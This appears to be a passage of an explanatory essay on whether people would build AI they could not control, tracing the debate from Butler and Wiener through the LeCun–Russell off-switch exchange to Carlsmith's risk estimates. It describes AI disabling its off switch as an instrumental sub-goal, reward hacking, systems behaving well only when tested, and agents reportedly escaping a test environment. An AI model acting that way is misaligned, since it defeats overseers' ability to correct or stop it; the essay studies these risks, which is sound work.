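# Would humans be foolish enough to build intelligent machines they could not control?

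## What the question asks and where it comes from

The idea that people might build machines cleverer than themselves and then fail to control them is older than the electronic computer. The English writer Samuel Butler raised it in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, and mathematicians took it up again in the 1950s, around the time that programs began to learn games such as checkers. The argument is partly about whether machines could become that clever and what they would then do, and partly about whether anyone would build such a machine without being sure of controlling it. A common reply is that nobody would be so stupid. Whether that reply is right depends on what the words mean, and several of them are ambiguous.

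### The terms

In this debate, an intelligent machine is one that does work that requires thought when a person does it. In 1960 that meant playing checkers; now it includes writing software and designing experiments. A *superintelligence* is a machine that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

An AI system's *objective* is whatever its makers build or train it to achieve. *Alignment* is the match between what the system pursues and what its makers and users intend. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, gave an ordinary example of how the two can differ in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A factory owner programs his bottle plant for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. The plant worked as programmed,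 but its objective was to make bottles, while the owner wanted to make a profit.

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or limit what an AI system does. It differs from poor alignment, which can occur while people still have control. The owner of the bottle plant, for example, could have shut it down at any time in those six months, had he known. A system might also pursue exactly what its makers intended and still be beyond correction, in which case everyone would depend on its never going wrong.

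*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Each round could leave people less time to notice faults and less influence over the design.

### Four things that "foolish enough" can mean

Sometimes "foolish enough" refers to an obvious blunder that a moment's thought would prevent, like looking for a gas leak with a lighted match. The psychologist Steven Pinker has this meaning in mind in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. His remedy for the malevolent, tamperproof computer of science fiction is "Don't build one," and he objects that the disaster stories need designers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI yet "so idiotic" that they give it control of the universe without testing it.

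People can also make an honest error about a hard problem. Suppose a couple extending their house hire a surveyor and an engineer and follow their advice exactly. In the first dry summer, the clay under the new wall shrinks and the wall cracks. Nobody was careless, but the ground was more difficult than anyone knew, and the survey had not covered the risk that mattered.

People can also produce a bad result that none of them chose. Parents drive their children to school because the road is too busy for walking, and the road is busy because parents drive. Each family is right to drive, given what the others do, because a family that stopped would put its own child at risk and barely reduce the traffic.

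Finally, a person can knowingly take a gamble. A cook puts her savings into a restaurant, aware that many restaurants fail. If hers fails, her friends may call her foolish, but she knew the odds and thought the possible reward was worth the risk. A developer of dangerous AI could reason the same way, but he would be risking other people's lives as well as his own savings, which changes the ethics of the gamble considerably.

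If every engineer in the field were sober and intelligent and tested everything, that would rule out the blunder. The engineers could still make an honest error, like the couple with the cracked wall, who had tests done. They could also be caught in a collective trap, like the parents on the school run, who understand the traffic perfectly well, or take a gamble, like the cook, who did her sums.

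Different evidence bears on each of these possibilities. Good sense and careful habits make a blunder less likely, but they help much less against an honest error, which depends on whether tests can reveal how a system will behave in conditions the testers never created. A collective trap depends on what each developer gains by moving early, and on whether anyone can get all of them to slow down together. The relevant facts about a gamble are the odds, the prize and who gets to decide whether to take it. Real cases will mix these. A company might gamble because it expects its rivals to gamble anyway, and then misjudge the odds.

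### What earlier writers expected people to do

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that The Press of Christchurch printed in June 1863, Butler argued that people were creating their own successors. He thought usefulness to people determines which machines survive, much as natural selection determines which animals do. People improve machines day by day because each improvement serves somebody, without anyone deciding to create a master. Butler expected little misery afterwards, because the machines would need people to feed and repair them and would treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs.

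His remedy was "war to the death", the immediate destruction of every machine. He argued that anyone who calls this impossible admits that the servitude has already begun. The tone is mock-solemn (he imagines his contemporaries' joy at a fertile union between two steam engines), and it is hard to tell how much he believed.

Butler still went on to use the piece in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as "The Book of the Machines", Osborne records in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. The people of Erewhon prohibited machinery, which is roughly what the letter had recommended. According to Sci Phi Journal, a few antique watches survive in their museums, and the narrator's own watch frightens and angers everyone who sees it and may bring him to trial. So Butler imagined both a society that could not stop building machines and one that stopped and gave up even its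 watches.

In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a 1951 lecture to the '51 Society at Manchester, the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, in the way Butler had described in *Erewhon*. The human reaction that interested him was resistance from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, a motive that has little to do with the survival of the species. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from 1951, in which Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he did not explain how they would recognize those moments. Even then, he thought, the species would feel greatly humbled.

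Nine years later, Wiener wrote that many people had "pooh-poohed" the danger Butler described because they believed that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, so the makers can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics its opponents had not foreseen. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine, but he argued that because the machine works faster than they do, they may not understand it until long after it has finished the job.

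That makes the off switch a weaker safeguard than it seems. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he gets no signal about where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator with a working switch but no information may not know that he should use it until it is too late. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once the machine has started, they need to be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He thought it quite likely that armed forces would let learning machines decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such machines would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear war to learn from would probably kill everyone who could program them. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might achieve a win under those rules even as the country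 was destroyed.

Wiener did not think any of this required stupidity. In his view, the public had based its attitude on an imperfect understanding of how modern machines work. The machines' owners wanted a slave that was both clever enough to help and wholly obedient, which is a contradiction. Scientists, he thought, were part of a process so long that fifty years of it are like a day in one person's life, and none of them could see far ahead. In an earlier passage, which Radical Notes reprints in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he had gone further and said that scientists could not even choose to suppress the new techniques, which "belong to the age". By 1960 he was asking them to use their full imagination about where the work might lead, and not to assume that faster was better. That is a rather weak safeguard, and he offered no other for the development of science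 as a whole.

The mathematician I. J. Good was keen to build an intelligent machine. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This is the earliest well-known statement of recursive self-improvement, and Gizmodo notes that discussions of AI rarely leave it out. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

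The condition is odd because the instructions for controlling the machine are to come from the machine itself, after somebody has built it. Good's readers have also tended to meet the passage on its own. The neuroscientist Christof Koch quotes it at length in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, but leaves out the paper's opening sentence. In that sentence, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) states that the survival of humanity depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good therefore thought that people had the strongest possible reason to build one. He also thought it more probable than not that they would do so within the twentieth century, which did not happen. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who himself thought that competition would force faster development, repeats this forecast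 in *Technological Singularity*.

The words "foolish enough" reached a wide audience in 2000 through Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had read the passage containing them in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was quoting it. The passage troubled Joy before he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning.

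The passage takes up the objection that people would "never be foolish enough" to give machines complete power over them. Kaczynski did not dispute this, but argued that machines could gain control without people handing it over or machines seizing it. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turned out better. In time, the decisions that keep society running would become too complicated for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This is close to Butler's argument, without the satire. It also shifts the question from building a machine to the years of relying on it afterwards, when there may be no single day on which anyone does anything foolish.

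Joy asked a friend, the computer designer Danny Hillis, about the problem, and in particular about Kurzweil's idea that people would merge with robots. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis seems to have found this comforting, though Kaczynski's argument relies on the same observation.

Joy based his own account of how people would behave on his working life. He had struggled for decades to make software reliable, and he thought engineers overestimate their ability to design things and miss the consequences in the excitement of discovery. He wrote that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology each advance by small, individually sensible steps that add up to great power and great danger. Companies, more than governments, were now taking those steps, under competitive pressure and for a great deal of money. He thought an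 intelligent robot might be possible by 2030.

Unlike Butler's letter, Joy's essay treats stopping as a practical possibility. He called for "relinquishment", meaning limits on developing technologies that are too dangerous, and cited the American decision to give up biological weapons as proof that a country could do it. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

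These writers had little evidence, so their forecasts deserve no special trust. Wiener had the checkers programs and Joy had his experience of software; the rest was reasoning and, in Butler's case, satire. But none of them made the danger depend on anyone being foolish. Butler and Kaczynski attributed it to convenience, Wiener to slow human understanding, Good to a promise of survival, and Joy to ambition and the market.

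### What companies are building now

The question is now a practical one because frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models of their time, say they are approaching such a machine. On December 1, 2026, Business Standard reported that two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had called the day before for limits on systems that could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that superintelligent systems should be planned for, and wanted a cap on how far such systems may exceed human intelligence. They argued that even a system designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people can no longer follow its decisions. Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, as a first step to slow recursive self-improvement.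 Anthropic says that its model Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits for eight computing tasks, revising its attempts against an automatic evaluator with no human input between rounds, and that some of the results beat published designs tenfold or more. Unreleased Claude models helped to find an algorithm that lowered the company's long-term confidence in parts of two new encryption standards, though it poses no practical threat to systems in use. METR, an independent group that measures AI capabilities, found Anthropic's systems improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the development. None of this amounts to superintelligence, and the circuit designs had an automatic score to guide the work, which much intellectual work lacks. Neither company has clearly defined the point at which a system becomes too capable to deploy.

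The question has four competing answers. Pinker thinks people would not be so foolish, because they test what they build and can choose not to build a dangerous machine. Wiener's reasoning implies that even careful people could lose control, because the problem is hard and the warning may come late. Vinge, and in part Joy, thought competition would drive sensible people to build the machine whatever they thought of it. Others accept that the danger is real but think the risk would be worth taking, a position close to the opening sentence of Good's paper.

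## The view that people would not be so foolish

Pinker sums up his case by advising people not to build a doomsday computer. He argues more fully in the same 2019 chapter that the disaster stories are "self-refuting" because they require both the machine and its designers to be brilliant and idiotic at the same time. In these stories, the machine is clever enough to rewire human brains, yet it wreaks havoc because it misunderstands a simple request. In one of his examples, an AI assigned to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town without regard for the people who drown.

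Pinker holds that weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install them. On this view, an AI that flooded the town would not be very intelligent. Chatbots that give sensible answers to vague requests lend this some support. But the argument shows only that a clever machine would understand what its makers meant, and the machine might still not act on that understanding. A good tax lawyer, for example, knows what the legislature intended and looks for the loophole anyway. Pinker himself writes earlier in the chapter that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He is explaining why a clever machine need not crave power, since human ambition comes from natural selection and computers did not evolve that way. By the same reasoning, a clever machine need not want what its makers want.

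Pinker's claim that the designers would test their machine first has better support. Rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent, and often by 99 percent, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits a culture of safety in which people came to value human life more, and governments and engineers studied accident statistics and responded with regulations, devices and better designs. He complains that people who predict an AI disaster write as if none of this had happened and engineers might suddenly give an untested machine control of the physical world.

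This is real evidence about how modern societies treat dangerous machinery, but only for one method, in which people get hurt, somebody counts the injuries, and the next model is safer. The method needs many small accidents, and survivors to learn from them. Pinker expects engineers to make AI safer in the same way, because they build it in steps, test it before use and keep adjusting it. That should work if weak systems misbehave in the same ways as strong ones, though it is disputed whether tests can reveal the danger in time.

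Pinker also thought that an AI with a will to power would be helpless without human cooperation. It would need faster processors, electricity and robots, and could get them only if its victims worked to give it control. Butler and Kaczynski would have agreed, but they expected people to cooperate because it was convenient. "Don't build one" is good advice if everybody recognizes the machine as a doomsday computer before work starts, but it is less useful if the machine begins as a helpful product and people hand over control of one thing at a time.

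### LeCun and the car without brakes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks that recognize images, defended a similar view on Facebook in 2019, when he was one of the company's leading AI researchers. He posted an article in which he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not create a drive for domination "any more than horns do". *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion that followed.

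A commenter, Elliot Olds, answered that nobody needs to build in such a drive. An AI whose goal is to make as much money as possible in the stock market would resist a shutdown, because a shutdown would stop it making money. Staying switched on would then be an *instrumental sub-goal*, something the system pursues only because it helps to reach another goal. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that very different goals lead to the same few sub-goals, such as survival and power. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, illustrated the argument with a robot that fetches coffee. If the robot's only goal is to fetch the coffee, it has a reason to stop anyone who might switch it off on the way.

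LeCun made five points in reply. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off. People would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. They would also have to be rather incompetent not to keep a way to add terms to the objective when the machine misbehaved unexpectedly. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. And a second machine built only to neutralize the first would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

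Later in the thread, he compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He granted that they would, but asked why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes.

LeCun included physical attack and the guard machine in case designers made mistakes, so he was not relying on their good sense alone. Zador similarly suggested "protector robots" at least as well armed as the coffee robots. Russell called this "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, took him to mean that the guards would have weapons and could also have badly chosen objectives. LeCun answered that they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over other AI systems. That limits the guards' role but does not explain how their makers would get their objectives right. LeCun also suggested that if an AI could foil people's attempts to set its objectives,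 an equally powerful AI could set them instead, much as one neural network can train another by judging its output. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed judge does not work.

The brakes are a bigger difficulty. Car makers know how to make them and can test them on the actual car at full speed. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher who largely sided with LeCun, asked why anyone would build machines that do not share human values, but then added that alignment is "still a research challenge". If so, a designer cannot simply decide to include it. LeCun's confidence therefore depends on safeguards being fairly easy to make, and he wrote that "simple terms in the objective" would prevent the behavior that worried Russell.

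### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell set up his example as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions and collects rewards. His robot could press a button that switched off the human. The same point holds in a milder version, in which the robot can only disable its own off switch, and the calculation is easy.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering a coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is a 1 percent chance that somebody will switch it off before it delivers. Its expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. A robot that maximizes its expected reward will therefore disable the switch, and the calculation does not involve fear, ambition or a wish to live. The result is the same for any chance of a shutdown above zero, as long as disabling the switch does not itself reduce the robot's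 reward.

LeCun's remedy is to penalize the robot for disabling the switch. If the designers subtract 0.05 for doing so, disabling the switch is worth 0.95 and leaving it alone is worth 0.99, so the robot leaves it alone. This works if the penalty is bigger than the expected loss from a shutdown. If the owner is more willing to use the switch and the chance of a shutdown is 10 percent, leaving it alone is worth only 0.90, and the robot will disable it despite the penalty.

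The length of the job matters even more. LeCun is right that the robot has no reason to stay on after delivering a single coffee. But suppose its objective is to deliver one coffee a day for 100 days, and each day there is a 1 percent chance that someone switches it off for good. It can expect to deliver about 63 coffees if it leaves the switch alone and 100 if it disables it, so a penalty of 0.05 is far too small to deter it from gaining the other 37. Open-ended objectives are ordinary things to want, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee or making money in the stock market, although LeCun would say that only a fool gives a machine one without safeguards.

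Even if the designers set the penalty very high, they would still have to say what it applies to. If it applies to disabling the switch, the robot can lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch, incur no penalty and expect the full 1. If the designers then add a term about doors, the robot may find it useful to send its owner on an errand. Each term discourages only the route it names. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many caveats to add each one explicitly.

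LeCun's answer was to keep adding objectives, since he thought they must always be open to correction. But if the designers might reprogram the robot to make tea, a robot that cares only about coffee has a reason to prevent it, just as it has a reason to disable its off switch. Either could stop it from getting the coffee. To keep its objective open to correction, the designers would have to solve the off-switch problem again.

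Zador also questioned whether attacking people is the best way to get the coffee, since they may fight back. Suppose disabling the switch carries a 3 percent chance that someone notices and scraps the robot before it delivers. That option is then worth 0.97, and the robot does better to leave the switch alone. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly the natural answer. Still, this protection depends on people being able to notice and retaliate, which would be harder against a more capable machine. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch, which would serve just as well as killing anyone. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

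Russell's remedy was to stop giving machines fixed objectives and make them uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 90 percent chance that bringing coffee is welcome, worth 1, and a 10 percent chance that it would do harm, worth −2. It also believes that its owner will use the off switch only if the coffee would do harm. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.9, because the owner prevents the bad outcome. If it disables the switch, it expects 0.9 minus 0.2, or 0.7. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch working even without a penalty for disabling it, but only while it remains unsure and trusts its owner's judgment. Since this is also a safeguard, Russell and LeCun agreed that machines should have safeguards, but Russell objected that the usual way of building AI, with a fixed and known objective, leaves this one out.

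The arithmetic proves Russell's narrow claim that a machine can have a reason to resist its owners without anyone having given it a survival instinct. It also supports LeCun about any danger that the designers have thought of and weighted correctly. It doesn't show how many ways of resisting real designers would miss, or whether real AI systems choose their actions as this robot does. In 2019 LeCun could say that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained each one in advance and it then did its task without regard to the objective. That is less reassuring now because companies run AI agents that pursue a task over many steps and decide how to do it.

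### Facebook's objectives

When Rossi asked why anyone would build machines not aligned with human values, Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time." One of his examples was the software that selects what people see on social media to get as many clicks as possible.

LeCun replied that objectives can change when problems appear. He said Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also taken steps to limit clickbait and favored posts shared by friends over posts directly from publishers.

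Russell said this supported his point, because Facebook had dropped the objective for being the wrong one. Its platform was extremely powerful, though not especially clever, because it connected with billions of people for hours every day. So a company had already put the wrong objective into a very powerful machine, which LeCun had said only very stupid people would do.

LeCun found the story unremarkable because early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts, and people fixed those problems as they came up. He proposed as common ground that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought the real disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people could no longer change.

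The Facebook example supports each side on a different point. The company's engineers were presumably neither stupid nor short of money, yet they chose an objective that the company later abandoned. This seriously weakens the claim that sensible people would not give a powerful system a bad objective. But the company noticed the problem and changed the objective, so the system was poorly aligned but still under control, like Wiener's bottle plant. The correction took years, and the company had that time because the software had no means of resisting.

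Russell doubted that people were as free to correct the system as LeCun suggested. The platform belonged to a corporation that pursued profit, so the public could not switch it off. LeCun also claimed that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied that nobody had designed fossil-fuel companies to threaten humanity, yet they had anticipated global warming five decades earlier and campaigned successfully to keep selling fuel. LeCun had already conceded that the laws which align companies and governments with the common good occasionally fail, and he called such failures a more immediate existential threat than AI. This concession is awkward for his side, because companies and governments would have to put the safeguards in place.

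### Unsafe products and normal technology

A commercial version of the argument relies less on people being wise. A company whose elevators fell would soon lose its customers, and lawsuits might well put it out of business before then. AI developers want hospitals, banks and governments to rely on their products, so they have a strong reason to make those products do what the buyer asks. On this view, alignment is part of what customers pay for, and a developer who neglects it loses business to competitors.

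The argument is strongest when the harm comes quickly, falls on the buyer and is easy to trace. It is weaker when the harm falls on others, as it did when advertisers paid for Facebook's click-maximizing feed and its users and the people around them suffered the side effects. It also fails if the first serious accident is so large that customers cannot switch to another company afterwards. Mallah saw strong pressure to make money from AI before it was safe enough, and *Can Humanity Survive AI* describes companies cutting corners on safety to win market share. The market rewards products that seem safe to customers when they buy them, which helps but does not prevent every harm.

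In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broader case that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control. They object to treating it as a new species with a will of its own. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish three stages: inventing a new AI method, turning it into products, and getting people and organizations to use the products. The last stage is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because institutions have to change their rules and habits.

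That delay gives people time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the point to the thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paper clips and consumes the world to do it. They argue that an AI would have to perform well in minor decisions long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that a system that took its orders so literally would fail at that stage. This improves on Pinker's version because it does not require the designers to foresee the fault, only to give the machine more responsibility slowly and pay attention. To keep AI under control, Narayanan and Kapoor propose familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what a system may access.

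Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* similarly groups AI with railroads, aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA. It argues that the best results in each case came from clear government standards and procedures that kept costs down for the companies. The article recommends that independent experts test and approve at least the more powerful systems, and it opposes leaving development entirely to firms that are trying to put one another out of business. So even this confident version of the view relies on outsiders to check the developers' work.

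The comparison with normal technology has two weak points. First, a machine that can tell minor jobs from important ones might do well in the minor ones in order to be trusted with the important ones. Second, slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not slow a company that uses AI in its own laboratory. Recursive self-improvement would take place there, where staff can use a new model the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more convincing about AI in the wider economy than about AI that builds AI.

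### One reckless person

Bengio, who tried to mediate in the 2019 discussion, thought that most of the dispute was about whether people could handle imperfect alignment. He was not sure they could, but it seemed reasonable to think they would learn to. He suspected that a 99.9 percent chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador, but not Russell when the stakes were existential.

He then raised a worry that the others had hardly discussed. Even with good safeguards, he asked, "how can we guarantee that no single human will act stupidly" and release a dangerous AI? Bengio thought greed for power was a more likely motive than stupidity, and added that the machine would not need to be superintelligent to cause great concern.

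Suppose twenty organizations can each build a dangerous system, and each has a 99 percent chance of handling it responsibly. If those chances are independent, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one will mishandle its system. LeCun asks why we would be so stupid, and most developers may well not be. But if one failure is enough, the sceptics have to show that even one failure among all the developers is unlikely.

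Pinker's accident statistics do not answer this worry, because they are averages. Roads can become 95 percent safer while some people still drive drunk, because each drunk driver can kill only a limited number of people. If one careless user could turn a technology against everybody, safety depends on how the most careless user behaves. LeCun's case addresses this only through his guard machines, which could in principle stop somebody else's rogue system, but they have to exist before the reckless person acts and work the first time.

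Bengio added that mistakes used to be limited and local because people were weak. As tools and organizations gain power, they can exploit gaps in the rules more easily, each gap does more harm, and people have less time to react. LeCun's method of correcting faults as they appear requires that time.

### What Pinker and LeCun have said since

LeCun kept this view as chatbots improved. In a later public debate with Bengio about extinction, he said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* reports that he considers AI less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity.

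*Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) quotes with approval Pinker's objection that people who worry about AI start from a couple of assumptions and then build a long chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This is a fair warning about detailed scenarios, since five independent steps that each have an even chance of being true have only a 3 percent chance of all being true. But it also applies to optimists who argue that nobody would be so foolish. Developers' good sense will keep everyone safe only if every developer notices the danger, knows how to prevent it and is willing to pay to do so.

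In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport, and stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the machine that uses human bodies as raw material for paper clips.

Pinker also made concessions in the letter, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report that relays an account by The Decoder. He admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly. The report describes it as ironic that many of the people driving the rush came from the community that had been warning about the risks. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks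 and AI agents without proper constraints. His remedy is careful safety engineering, backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control.

In 2019 Pinker predicted that engineers and companies in a safety-conscious society would treat AI as they had learned to treat other dangerous machines. If this second-hand account of his remark about recklessness is accurate, he now seems to think that the companies have behaved worse than he predicted, and he is asking for the oversight he had expected a healthy society to provide. That would make it harder for him to appeal to people's good sense, though he can still consistently reject extinction scenarios for his other reasons.

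One of those other reasons is that he does not regard intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing. He thinks a mind is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers that although "bigger" can be a vague word, a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person, and GPT-6 is just as plainly more intelligent than GPT-3. He adds that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 later did easily. Alexander has the stronger argument, at least about the trend so far. But Pinker could be wrong about intelligence and still be right that nobody would give a more capable machine control.

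Other sceptics also remain unconvinced. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk asked the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan about a 2026 security incident at the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI agents left the controlled environment where they were supposed to stay and coordinated with one another. Kaplan did not rule out AI destroying humanity, but he thought it about as likely as hostile aliens landing and called it "a made-up risk" that people had learned from films. He might be right about extinction, but the incident is still troubling for anyone who relies on testing, because the agents got out during a test.

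Pinker wrote about the subject again in November in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker puts the passage under the heading "Really? Really?", which is what Alexander had said he would like to ask Pinker after each of his sentences. Pinker also remains suspicious of numerical estimates of the risk of extinction, such as Alexander's, which range from one in five to one in three. *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast with Pinker from the same week, also discusses where such precise-sounding odds come from.

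The scenario in *AI 2027* is lurid, and Pinker is entitled to doubt it, but it does not have the flaw he found in the older stories, where gifted designers forget to test what they have built. By his own summary, the AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved". The people in the story have evidence that the machine is safe, but that evidence is misleading.

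## The view that careful people could still lose control

The people in *AI 2027* test their system, and it passes. On the view that careful people could still lose control, a developer can hire good engineers, test for months, act on every bad result, and still release a system with a flaw that appears only once people rely on it. That would be an honest error, and Pinker's premise that engineers test what they build does not rule it out.

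### How a flaw could get past the tests

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behavior line by line. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts a system's internal numbers until the system scores well on some measure, but a system that scores well may not do what the engineers wanted. Carlsmith (2021) collects examples in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. One AI was rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-racing course, and it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another was supposed to grasp an object while people rated its attempts, and it learned to move its hand so that it only looked to them as if it was grasping the object.

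Carlsmith admits that such faults are generally easy to fix in weak systems. For example, anyone can see that a boat is going in circles. The grasping example is more worrying because people who rate work they cannot fully follow will reward whatever looks right to them, and as AI improves, more of its work will be too hard for them to follow fully.

Training can also go wrong when the measure is exactly right. Suppose engineers train a system to get out of mazes, and every exit in the training mazes has a green arrow beside it. A system that looks for exits and a system that looks for green arrows will get the same scores. The engineers will see the difference only if an arrow is somewhere other than the exit. Some researchers see human evolution as a similar case, because it favored people who passed on their genes but produced people who want sex and status and who use birth control.

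More testing helps, but tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet. If a system does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000, and its developer tries it on 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90 percent chance that the developer sees nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will do harm about ten times a day. A bigger test would catch this fault, provided that the test tasks resemble the real ones. But some real situations, such as running a national power grid, are hard to imitate, and nobody would let an unproven system control a real grid as a test.

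Even a large and realistic test can mislead if the system behaves differently when it is being tested, and a system needs little intelligence to do that. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from multiplying too fast. After each mutation, his program measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying in the test environment and carry on outside it. Ofria then randomized the test's inputs to make it harder to recognize, and the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them passed. This took no planning by the organisms, because the program deleted the fast copiers it detected and left the others to multiply.

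A capable AI system could reach the same result by reasoning. If it can work out that behaving well in tests leads to release, and that release would help it pursue its objective, then it would behave well in tests as a means to that objective, just as the coffee robot disabled its off switch as a means to its own.

### Carlsmith's six claims

Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070. They concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy. He gave each claim a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

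| Claim, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
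| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate came to about 5 percent, but he called it highly unstable. When he used his lowest and highest estimates for each claim, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also noted that most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it, which may have biased his judgment.

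Pinker's complaint about long chains of assumptions partly applies here. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the total, which would make the danger look too small. Carlsmith checked for this by compressing the argument into three claims, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent.

The numbers are one thoughtful person's opinion, but the breakdown shows where people disagree. Someone who is now certain of the first claim and keeps the other probabilities gets about 8 percent. Someone who is certain of the first three claims gets about 25 percent, so the result depends heavily on the third.

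### Why a flawed system would be tempting

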